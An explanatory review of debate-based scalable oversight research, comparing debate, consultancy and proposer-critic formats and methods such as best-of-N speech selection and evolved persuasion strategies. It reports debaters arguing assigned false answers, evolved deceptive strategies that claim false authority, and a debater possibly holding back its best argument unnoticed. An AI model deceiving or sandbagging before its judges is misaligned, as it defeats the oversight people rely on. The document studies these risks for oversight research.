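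The consultants' performance explains most of this. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. They would have been right about 50% of the time if the consultant had written nothing, so GPT-4's false arguments helped them find the right answer. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges caught GPT-4 in badly executed lies or got it to produce good arguments for the other side. When it was honest, judges found no such clues and could remain in doubt.

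This explains why debate seemed not to help. An opponent is useful because it exposes what a dishonest expert hides, and GPT-4 hid very little. This weakness can therefore make debate look accurate when an experimenter reports only judge accuracy, and pointless when they compare it with consultancy. If the model lied as well as the human consultants did, judges would probably be less accurate in both debate and consultancy, but their accuracy should fall more in consultancy.

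The students and GPT-4 differed in more than practice. GPT-4 had been trained to be an honest assistant, and it did not receive the feedback that the students did. Michael and colleagues say that they may not have worked on GPT-4's prompt enough to bring out its abilities. They also added AI debaters only in July, so the mix of participants differed between conditions. They acknowledge that the students, too, could have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily.

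The judge saw the two speeches only after both debaters had submitted them, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay would have revealed who was dishonest. A false case therefore seems to need more preparation, even for experienced debaters. A prompted model with the same word limit and instructions on both sides gets no extra time for the false side unless it reasons for longer on its own.

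### Forbidding concessions

By 2026, experimenters were writing a ban on conceding into the rules. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro et al., October 2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters. The instructions tell each debater "You are not allowed to concede or abandon your assigned statement", and repeat this before every speech. They also require it to keep to its side "even if it conflicts with your prior knowledge".

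The group wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of sustained fusion energy, and the false one is that it never sustained fusion reactions. Each debater spoke three times, for up to 100 words each time, and the group judged every debate in both orders to cancel any advantage from speaking order. Neither side had a source that the judge could not see. The judges were at a disadvantage because they knew less about the subject or, in the case of the models, were less capable overall.

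The group measured judges' accuracy before and after they read a debate. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, each of whom saw only one debate or consultancy. The model judges in the table below were not told what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
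| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Debate helped people, especially when the researchers combined several people's verdicts and gave confident judges more weight, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But the people who read a debate had started well below chance, and they finished only nine points above those who read a consultancy, so some of their gain may be due to an unlucky start.

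The model judges already knew many of the facts, which left less room for improvement. The group also ran versions that instructed each judge to hold a true or a false general belief about the topic. In these, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 50.3% to 60.1%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed overall. The debate mostly reinforced the beliefs its judges had been given, making those with a true belief slightly more accurate (91.4% to 93.4%) and those with a false one slightly less accurate (13.1% to 8.1%).

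The results mainly measure judges' accuracy, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the debaters obeyed the ban. If the debater on the false side had openly given up in most debates, human readers should have scored far above 57.6%. Gemma's fall from 72.3% to 47.5% also suggests that the false side argued well enough to persuade a small model, although 47.5% is close to chance and Gemma may have lost track of the argument. The evidence points to fewer blatant concessions than Khan's team saw, but the ban alone cannot explain this, because the model and the questions also differed.

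A ban is also easiest to enforce against the most visible failures. A debater can obey the ban and still hint that its assigned side is wrong, or write a speech with no content. It may also hold back its best false argument, and nobody reading the transcript would know.

### Measuring the gap between sides

Swapping sides and averaging the two win rates cancels the advantage of having the easier answer, but it also hides most signs of reluctance.

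Suppose two equally skilled models, both willing to lie, debate a set of questions. Each wins 60% of its debates on the correct side and 40% on the false side, so its average is 50%. If both are instead so reluctant to lie that each wins 90% on the correct side and 10% on the false side, the average is still 50%. Judge accuracy has risen from 60% to 90%, but the reason can't be inferred from the average win rate.

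Reporting the two win rates separately, as Khan and colleagues also do with their ratings, shows the gap between them. The gap still combines three things: how much easier the truth is to defend, how much the judge already knew, and how far the debater on the false side fell short of its best.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a measure of the gap that works for any oversight method, with or without an opponent. They run the method twice on the same question. In one run the model, which they call the agent, argues for the true answer, and the judge ends up giving that answer a probability p₁. In the other run the agent argues for the false answer, and the judge gives the false answer a probability p₂. The agent score difference is

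log p₁ − log p₂.

If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. They do add up to one when two copies of a model debate by speaking simultaneously, because swapping the copies leaves the transcript the same. The measure then contains the same information as the judge's confidence in the truth. For example, a judge who is 80% confident in the true answer gives a difference of log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39.

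The agent score difference is meant to show how much more a model would gain by telling the truth than by lying. A judge can be very accurate even when this difference is zero. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues give the example of a judge who believes whatever the agent says and lets it choose which answer to defend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems, so this judge would be very accurate. But the agent score difference would be zero, because the judge gives a lie the same probability as the truth, and training with such a judge would do nothing to discourage lying.

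To account for what the judge already knew, the researchers also calculate the same difference for a judge who answers without hearing any argument. Any excess over that baseline comes from the method. In their own small test, with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o-mini as judge, debate had the largest difference and consultancy did worse than the judge alone. They scored with squared errors instead of logarithms because the logarithm of a probability of zero is infinite.

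The agent score difference does not show why the dishonest agent did badly. If p₁ is 0.8 and the false side keeps conceding, so that p₂ is only 0.05, the difference is about 2.77. That is almost ten times the 0.29 in the earlier example, and it makes the oversight method look far better at discouraging lies. If a different prompt stopped the concessions and raised p₂ to 0.6, the difference would fall back to 0.29 with no change to the method or the judge. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on the assumption that current models can imitate untruthful behaviour "reasonably well".

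Running the comparison with two kinds of debater would test that assumption. The questions, opponent and judge would stay the same, and the experimenter would change only something that affects how well the model lies, for example by using the chain of four prompts or a helpful-only version of the model. If p₂ rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the original debater's false-side shortfall (how much less persuasively it argued than it could have) was at least 0.3 in the judge's probability. The true shortfall could be larger, because an untried debater might lie even better.

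## Letting the debater choose which answer to defend

A debater's ability to argue for an assigned false answer would matter less if debaters chose which answer to defend. In the 2018 proposal, the agents state their own answers. Michael and colleagues recommend training debaters the same way, with a model coming up with an answer and then trying to convince an AI judge of it. A debater rewarded for winning would pick the answer it expected to win with. If true answers are easier to defend, it would usually pick the true one, and experiments that assign sides at random would test a situation that training rarely produces.

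### Choosing the answer that wins

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, worked out when this would happen for a single adviser with no opponent. In open consultancy, the adviser picks a side and training rewards it for convincing the judge. After training, the user takes whichever side the adviser picks as the answer.

Suppose the best case for the true answer convinces the judge 60% of the time, and the best case for the false answer 50% of the time. A consultant with an assigned side argues each answer equally often, so the judge is right 60% of the time in one half of the sessions and 50% in the other, or 55% overall. A consultant that can choose its side, knows these odds and wants to win always picks the true answer, so a user who accepts its choice is always right. If the odds are reversed, the judge is right 45% of the time with assigned sides, and the consultant that can choose always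 picks the false answer. Free choice therefore makes the consultant's answer certain even when one side has only a small advantage. Even a consultant that would like to mislead the user wins more often by defending the true answer wherever that answer is more convincing.

Roger also expects free choice to encourage honest reasoning. Some mathematical statements can only be settled by a long calculation. If a debater with an assigned side does such a calculation in front of the judge, the result will support its opponent half the time, so training would teach it not to start. An open consultant can calculate first and then defend the result. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat both debate and assigned consultancy on QuALITY if the consultant were trained by reinforcement learning.

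A commenter on the post objected that nothing guarantees the truth is more convincing when nobody argues the other side. An expert can write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a layperson might accept whichever one they saw. In a debate, the layperson sees both and can accept only one. Another commenter, who had helped design the fifty-fifty version of consultancy, agreed that open consultancy was a good baseline but thought it should be compared with an open form of debate. They also worried that judges would stop checking an adviser that was usually right. Directing judges' attention to the adviser's errors would bring the odds that it was right back towards one half, as in the original design.

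To address the problem of trust, Roger proposes that the judge score each argument as if the side had been assigned at random. If the judge trusted the debater's choice of side every time, it would give every argument the highest score, and training could not raise the score further.

It is not yet known whether a model trained in this way would learn to defend answers it thinks are wrong. In the discussion under Kenton and colleagues' post, Roger said he was most excited about the experiment that would test this. Carro and colleagues' study suggests that it might, because the prompted models often took the side that the described judge would favour.

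### Open debate and open consultancy in 2024

Kenton and colleagues tested letting the debater choose its answer, without training the models, which are now old. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models, Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B. The study used 128 questions from each of nine datasets and reduced the options for each question to the correct one and a random wrong one. In three datasets, the judge could not see the article that contained the answer. In five "closed" datasets, covering subjects such as mathematics and logic, nothing was hidden from the judge. The last dataset had questions with images.

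Kenton's team inferred which side the model would have chosen rather than letting it choose. They first ran ordinary sessions with assigned sides, holding two consultancies on every question, one for each answer, and debates between copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then took the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked the question directly, with the article if there was one, and treated it as the model's choice. For open consultancy, they kept the session in which the consultant defended that answer and discarded the other. For open debate, they kept every debate and called the debater defending that answer the protagonist and its opponent the antagonist.

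Overall judge accuracy must be the same in open debate as with assigned sides, because the debates are the same. The relabelling makes it possible to separate the debates where the protagonist was right from those where it was wrong.

The model gave its preferred answer to a plain question, with no judge to persuade, so the experiment shows what happens when a model defends the answer it believes. This also limits what the results show about training, since a model trained to win might choose a different answer.

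### When the chooser is wrong

Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the correct answer on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the closed questions and 71% of the questions with images. In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when the consultant was right and did badly when it was wrong, because they were about equally convinced either way. In open debate, judges were slightly less accurate than in open consultancy when the protagonist was right, and much more accurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues give the exact judge accuracies only in charts.

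Whether open consultancy or open debate has the higher overall accuracy depends on how often the chooser is right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a judge in open consultancy is 90% accurate when the chooser is right and 20% accurate when it is wrong, while a judge in open debate is 80% and 50% accurate. If the chooser is right 88% of the time, consultancy gives 81.6% accuracy and debate 76.4%. If it is right 71% of the time, consultancy gives 69.7% and debate 71.3%. The two formats are equally accurate when the chooser is right 75% of the time.

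Open consultancy had higher overall accuracy than debate on questions with a hidden article. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse in debate. Kenton's team had at first mistakenly chosen the consultant's side based on the weak judge's own answers. The corrected charts from July 2024 show better results for open consultancy than the original charts did.

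Kenton and colleagues still prefer open debate as a source of training rewards, because it matters most that a weak judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. In the invented example, consultancy would reward 80% of the model's mistakes, while debate would reward 50%. A developer who wanted only the best answer today might reasonably choose consultancy, or skip the judge and trust the model.

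Kenton's team also compared open consultancy with assigned consultancy. Judges were about equally accurate in both when the consultant argued for the correct answer, but less accurate in open consultancy when it argued for the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues suggest this is because the questions a consultant gets wrong by itself are harder than average, whereas random assignment makes it defend wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike.

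Another possible explanation is that a consultant argues for a false answer better when it believes that answer. In many sessions with an assigned wrong answer, the consultant knew the right one, and its arguments may have revealed this to the judge. Comparing questions that the judge finds equally hard without help could separate the two explanations. If judges still did worse when the consultant believed its wrong answer, difficulty would not be the whole explanation.

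### How often someone still defends a false answer

In open debate, only one debater chooses which answer to defend, and the other defends the remaining answer. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 two-option questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same question. Copies of this model play every role.

| Format | Questions on which someone defends a false answer | Defender believes the other answer | Defender believes the false answer |
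|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned consultancy | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Open consultancy | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Assigned debate | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Open debate | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Debate where both sides choose | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Proposer and critic | 28 | 0 | 28 |

Open debate has as many false sides as assigned debate. The antagonist is a copy of the protagonist, so it would have chosen the same answers. On the 80 questions where the protagonist is right, the antagonist has to defend a false answer that it doesn't believe. On the other 20, the protagonist defends a false answer that it believes, and the antagonist has to defend a true answer that it doesn't believe. If the antagonist argues badly against its own belief, this helps the judge on the 80 questions and hinders the judge on the 20.

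Kenton and colleagues propose a version in which both debaters choose freely and may pick the same answer. Neither debater would have to lie, but two copies of one model would pick the same answer and so would not oppose each other. On the 20 questions where the model is wrong, the judge would hear both debaters defend the wrong answer.

The last row describes a format in which one model, the proposer, writes its own solution and another, the critic, says whether it agrees. The figures assume that the critic judges both right and wrong solutions correctly nine times out of ten. The critic therefore attacks 8 of the 80 correct solutions by mistake. The proposer also defends 20 wrong solutions, and the critic catches 18 of them and endorses the other 2. Copies of one model disagree here because checking a solution is a different task from finding one, and is often easier.

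The zero in that row applies to prompted models at the start of the debate. A sound objection may convince a proposer that its solution is wrong, and if the rules forbid it to change position, it then has to keep defending that solution. A critic trained to win might also learn to attack solutions it recognises as correct.

### Proposers and critics in 2026

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this format with prompted models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). The same model played proposer and critic, and a weaker model from the same developer was the judge. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic read it and declared whether it agreed. Both then wrote two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and neither could change position. The judge saw the problem and the whole exchange and decided whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, open consultancy, the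 proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where test cases show whether a program works, and the 120 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. In each puzzle, the solver has to infer a rule from examples and produce a grid of coloured squares.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones. They avoided accuracy because it gives too high a score to a judge that approves everything. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, such a judge is 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 is only 0.378. The table gives each model's success rate when solving the problems alone and the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, when debate replaced consultancy.

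| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

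Of the five changes, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair depends partly on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt, consultancy improved and the gain fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable estimate. On programming, they also added a second independent consultant to check whether debate won only because it used more computation, but this did not close the gap.

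Where debate helped, it mostly led judges to approve fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Approving a wrong solution is the worse error if the verdicts are used as training rewards, because it reinforces the model's mistake.

### Where the critic did not help

Elasky's team looked for a measurement that would separate the three debaters that gave a benefit from the two that did not. The difference between solving and checking did not separate them, because every debater was better at checking solutions (76–91%) than at solving the problems (60–74%).

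The successful pairings differed from the others in how well the critic told correct solutions from wrong ones, compared with a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. In the three successful pairings the critic was clearly better, and a judge that read the critic's argument scored within three points of the critic. In the gpt-oss pairing the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better, so neither judge could gain much from the critic.

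The judge also has to check the critic's claims. Elasky's team reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict and counted how often it had worked through the problem itself. In the successful pairings, the judge did so in 91–100% of debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67–82% of consultancies but only 16–31% of debates, because it tended to summarise the arguments when there was a critic. The smaller Qwen judge did so in 61–67% of consultancies and 25–53% of debates.

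Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and neither held in the two failures, so these five pairings cannot show which condition matters more. Elasky and colleagues call the explanation a hypothesis. Kenton's team had seen a similar problem with judges in 2024. They read twelve debates on logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, and traced eleven of the errors to the judge's own logic. The debater defending the correct answer had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use that point.

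Later figures make the checking less reassuring. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal reported that the judge in the larger Qwen pairing, one of those that nearly always checked, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. The questions that critics get wrong are probably harder, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky et al. suggest that judges were largely rubber-stamping the critic's verdict. The transcript review could not have shown this, because the checking rates covered only correct verdicts.

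In Julian Michael's 2023 design, debaters tried to mislead the judge. A commenter who had worked on debates of that kind wrote that Elasky and colleagues' format sounded like "a scaffolded grader". The objection is fair, because it is easier for a judge to use good advice from a critic that says what it thinks than to see through a skilled liar. Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial and plan to train models in both kinds of debate. The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favoured debate, so the team recalculated the results with balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions. The three gains remained, at 13.1 to 14.3 points.

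### Debate without rebuttals

Elasky's team then removed the speeches after the critic's opening, so that the judge saw only the solution and the critic's assessment. In the three successful pairings, the scores barely changed, and the verdicts matched those from the full debates 94–99% of the time. Kenton's team also found no significant effect when they cut debates from three rounds to one. The 2018 argument for debate relies on successive replies making a lie harder to defend, but prompted models do not seem to benefit from them. They may not know how to use the extra rounds, and both teams leave open whether training would change this.

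Removing the proposer's defence had a larger effect. The June post adds mathematics problems, with the following macro-F1 scores.

| Proposer and critic / judge | Full debate | Solution and critic's opening | Solution and proposer's defence | Solution only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

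In mathematics, debate scores 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points higher than consultancy (the third column of scores). Compared with a judge that sees only the solution, it gains 4.9 points for the larger Qwen pair but loses 0.4 and 5.0 points for the other two. Much of debate's apparent benefit therefore comes from consultancy making judges worse. Elasky's team read the transcripts and found that an unopposed proposer often persuaded the judge to approve a wrong solution. On programming and puzzles, the three successful pairings beat the solution-only judge by 15 to 19 points, so the critic does add information there.

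### Unequal players

The guarantee that honest debaters win assumes that the two sides are equally able, but the judge's ability also matters. Elasky's results concern the gap in ability between critic and judge. If the critic is no better than the judge at recognising mistakes, its advice helps little, but if it is much better, a judge that cannot check its claims has to trust them. The larger Qwen judge showed this risk when it had low recall on cases where the critic was wrong. Critics and judges from the same developer may also make the same mistakes, which Elasky and colleagues planned to test by mixing model families.

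If the critic is better at checking solutions than the proposer is at finding them, it will catch many wrong ones. But a proposer much stronger than its critic could make mistakes that the critic cannot find, and the judge would then hear both debaters agree on a wrong solution. Elasky's experiments cannot show how often this happens, because the same model played both roles.

The remaining gap is between how well a single model argues one side and how well it argues the other. Kenton's team gave each debater two Elo ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. All the debaters rated higher when defending correct answers, though part of that gap may come from reluctance to lie.

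Unequal ability can distort a debate's result. Suppose that, under the Elo formula, arguing for the truth is worth 100 rating points. If two debaters are equally able and both try their hardest, the judge is right 64% of the time. If the debater on the false side is 150 points stronger, accuracy falls to 43%, which is worse than chance. If both debaters are instead copies of a model that performs 150 points worse when defending a falsehood, accuracy rises to 81%, but 150 of the 250 points between the two sides come from the model's weakness at lying.

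## Making prompted debaters more persuasive without training

A model that usually argues badly for false claims may still occasionally write a good argument for one. An experimenter can therefore get a stronger debater by sampling many speeches and keeping only the best. This takes far fewer resources than training, and researchers use it both to build better debaters and to estimate how training would change them.

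### Best-of-N selection

In their main experiments, Khan and colleagues had each debater write sixteen versions of every speech. Software checked the quotations in each version. A scoring model that could not see the story then read the debate so far, one version of the speech, and a stock reply from the opponent, "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." The model had to name the right answer in a single token, and the version's score was the probability it gave to the debater's answer. The highest-scoring version went into the debate.

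In one of their examples, the debater argues that a story's narrator does not see a man called Ildwar Gorb as a hero. A version that quotes the narrator suspecting a swindle and telling Gorb goodbye scores 99.98%. Another version quotes the narrator admitting he could appreciate Gorb's cleverness, which helps the other side a little, and scores 95.4%.

A short formula gives the strength of this kind of selection. Suppose there is a pool of N speeches, ranked by score from 1 (worst) to N (best). The experimenter draws n of them at random, possibly drawing the same one twice, and keeps the best. The chance of keeping the speech of rank r is

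(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

Here (r/N)ⁿ is the chance that all n draws have rank r or lower. Subtracting the chance that they all rank below r gives the chance that the best draw has rank exactly r. With four speeches and two draws, the chance of picking each speech, from worst to best, is 1/16, 3/16, 5/16, and 7/16. A single draw would pick each speech a quarter of the time, while ten draws would pick the best one 94% of the time.

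The same formula works for solutions to a problem, which can be right or wrong. Drawing more solutions makes the scorer's top-ranked one more likely to be selected, whether or not it is right. Suppose two of four solutions are right. If the scorer ranks those two highest, accuracy rises from 50% with one draw to 75% with two and 99.9% with ten. If it ranks a wrong solution first and the right ones second and third, accuracy is still 50% with two draws but only 6% with ten.

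### Critique and refinement

Khan's team also tried having the debater revise its draft speech. A critic model that could see the story wrote several short criticisms, a scoring model picked the most helpful one, and the debater used it to rewrite the speech. Typical criticisms were that the speech repeated a quotation, misquoted the story or overlooked a better passage.

Revising speeches in response to critiques worked less well than selecting the best of several speeches. When GPT-4-Turbo picked the best of four speeches, it won 56.6% of its debates against a version that revised its speeches using the best of sixteen critiques. The revising version won only 50.4% of its debates against GPT-4-Turbo with neither method. Khan and colleagues suggest that writing a useful critique is harder than recognising a good argument. Revision also led debaters to make more concessions, which would have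 lowered their ratings.

Combining the methods did not help either. A debater that used four drafts, eight critiques and four rewrites was weaker than best-of-16, which also takes sixteen model calls. Showing Claude 2.1 eight past debates as examples raised its rating slightly, but showing it 32 lowered it. Picking the best of eight speeches was far more effective than either.

### Twenty debaters in a tournament

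Khan and colleagues used these methods to create debaters that varied in persuasiveness. They applied different amounts of selection and critique to four models, all now long superseded (GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3), to make twenty debaters. These played four rounds in a Swiss tournament, where each player meets opponents of similar strength. Every match covered 291 QuALITY questions, and the debaters swapped sides, so the 40 matches produced 80 win rates.

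The researchers then looked for the Elo ratings whose predicted win rates came closest to the observed ones, measured by squared error. Besides an overall rating, each debater received one rating for defending correct answers (Eᶜ) and another for defending incorrect ones (Eᴵ). When debater 1 has the correct side, its predicted win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ᴵ − E₁ᶜ)/400)).

Unlike the overall rating, these two require an answer key.

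The choice of model mattered more than the amount of selection. Across all judges, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had a rating of 141, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 had 79 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60, where zero is Claude 2.1 without selection. GPT-4-Turbo did no better choosing from 32 speeches than from 16, perhaps because Khan's team had also raised the randomness of its sampling.

Every model was more persuasive on the correct side, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher overall ratings. On 400 other questions, copies of the same debater argued against each other, and judge accuracy rose with the debater's rating for three different model judges. So in debate, optimising for persuasiveness helped the correct side more than the incorrect one.

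In consultancy, by contrast, selection improved consultants on the false side more than those on the correct side, and judge accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained with RLHF already argue well for correct answers, so they have more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The debate scores fit this explanation, because the sixteen speeches for the false side varied more in quality than those for the correct side. But better false speeches did not win more often once the opponent's speeches had also improved.

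Discarding the models' clumsiest lies made judges more accurate. This is evidence that debate does not work only because of the false-side shortfall, since accuracy should then have fallen. Khan's team nevertheless call their result weak evidence for the 2018 claim, and the result depends on the quotation checker. Stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, so much of the improvement from selection may have come from better choice of evidence. When the researchers removed quotations, the false side could lie more easily and accuracy fell.

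The table shows judge accuracy in the main experiments, where all debaters and consultants used GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The figure for people who read the story comes from the QuALITY dataset.

| Judge | Question and answers only | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

For the model judge, debate closed about three-fifths of the gap between not knowing the story and having read it. The 60% for people comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 88% could be higher partly because the questions in the debates were easier.

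The table does not show how much selection contributed, and the evidence of its effect is much weaker with human judges. Khan's team ran several smaller experiments before the main one, beginning with GPT-4 debaters that used neither selection nor critique. Judge accuracy was between 86% and 92% in all the debates with GPT-4 models, although each batch had different questions. Accuracy was lower with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as debaters, but it was about the same for both, despite a 139-point difference in their ratings. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and models. Their claim that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts therefore rests mainly on results from model judges.

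### Evolving strategies for persuasion or for truth

Best-of-N selection starts over with every speech, so a tactic that wins one debate does not carry over to the next. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, applied selection to the debaters' instructions, which persist between debates.

The researchers began with 35 strategies, five in each of seven styles, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. Some were a single line, like "You use logical deduction to win debates" or "You invent data". In each of twenty generations, the strategies competed in debates on QuALITY questions, the researchers removed the worse half of each style, and a language model wrote new variants of the rest. As a control, they kept the worst strategies in one style, inept persuasion, and its ratings fell as expected. The debaters, the judge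 and the model that wrote the variants were all Qwen2.5 models, with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters.

The researchers ran the process twice. In one version, a strategy's rating went up when it won debates. In the other, strategies worked in pairs, one for each side, and a pair's rating went up when the judge found the correct answer. The researchers mainly compared the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the questions used during evolution minus accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap means the strategies had adapted to particular questions. The gaps below are in percentage points.

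| Questions | 7B, persuasion | 7B, truth | 32B, persuasion | 32B, truth | 72B, persuasion | 72B, truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27 | 11.67 | 1.52 | 3.33 | −7.11 | 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77 | 4.67 | −1.92 | 0.00 | −2.27 | −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08 | 4.75 | 0.04 | 2.45 | −0.71 | 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37 | 0.22 | −0.29 | −1.90 | −0.41 | 2.77 |

Persuasion had a smaller accuracy gap between old and new questions than truth did in ten of the twelve conditions. The largest difference, 13.94 points, came from the smallest model on only three questions. With 100 questions, persuasion's gap was smaller by 0.6 points for the 7B model and 3.2 points for the 72B model, but larger by 1.6 points for the 32B model. A small gap also does not mean high accuracy, since a strategy that does equally badly on old and new questions has no gap. Reedi and colleagues say that persuasion often matched or beat truth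 on new questions, but they give those accuracies only in a chart. They also chose the wrong answer for each debate by its position in the dataset, so it was not always the most tempting one.

The truth objective may have been a weak comparison. It rewarded both debaters when the judge was right, including the one on the false side, so a debater that gave up whenever the story contradicted its assigned answer would have scored well. Khan's team had warned against optimising debaters for judge accuracy for this reason.

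Evolution for persuasion improved the strategies. Their average rating, excluding the inept style, was 544, compared with 412 for the same number of strategies written from examples without evolution, which the researchers describe as a best-of-N style baseline. In one set of runs with the 7B model and ten questions, strategies with higher ratings also led to higher judge accuracy on new questions (correlation 0.892).

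Some of the evolved strategies were deceptive. In one run, logical strategies led for most of the twenty generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Strategies descended from the deceptive ones had the debater present itself as the leading authority and emphasise a broad consensus. These strategies won debates before a judge with no quotation checker, even though a debater's credentials have no bearing on what happens in a short story. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone because it can encourage deception.

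### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In both studies, debaters defended answers that the researchers picked, so the results do not show whether selecting for winning makes a model's own answers more accurate. In 2026, the scalable oversight team at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this with proposers and critics. They measured proposer accuracy, reasoning that a judge can be wrong fairly often and still give a training signal that improves the model's solutions.

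The instructions required the critic to argue that the solution was wrong and the proposer to defend it, and forbade both from conceding. One of them therefore always argued a false side. Elasky's team instead let the critic say whether it agreed.

For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions, then 50 critiques of each solution. The longest version added 20 rebuttals to each critique, which brought the total to about 52,500 model calls and around $500 per question. A weaker judge read every branch of this tree and answered yes or no to whether the solution was correct. The branch's score was the judge's probability of "yes" divided by its combined probability of "yes" and "no".

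The team then worked backwards through the tree. They favoured high-scoring rebuttals to each critique, because the proposer's goal is to win the judge's approval, and low-scoring critiques of each solution. This gave each solution a value, its expected score after this selection, which the team used to apply best-of-n to the solutions. With the rank formula, they could calculate proposer accuracy for any strength of selection on either side without sampling again.

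Here is an invented example with two solutions and four critiques of each.

| Solution | Judge's score after each critique | Average | After the critic picks its best of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Wrong | 0.95, 0.9, 0.75, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The last column gives the lowest score a weight of 7/16, the next lowest 5/16, and so on. Without selection among the critiques, the wrong solution has the higher value, and a proposer that keeps the better of two draws ends up with the right solution only 25% of the time. When the critic can also select, the one critique that exposed the error counts for more, as it should with an optimised critic, and the proposer ends up with the right solution 75% of the time.

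The 28 questions were programming problems from LiveCodeBench, grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F, which the models had to prove in Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. The researchers picked questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6, the main debater, solved in more than 5% and at most 60% of its attempts, so there was room to improve. GPT-5.4-mini and GLM-5.2 also served as debaters. The main judge was Qwen3.6-35B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma4-12B judged in further runs.

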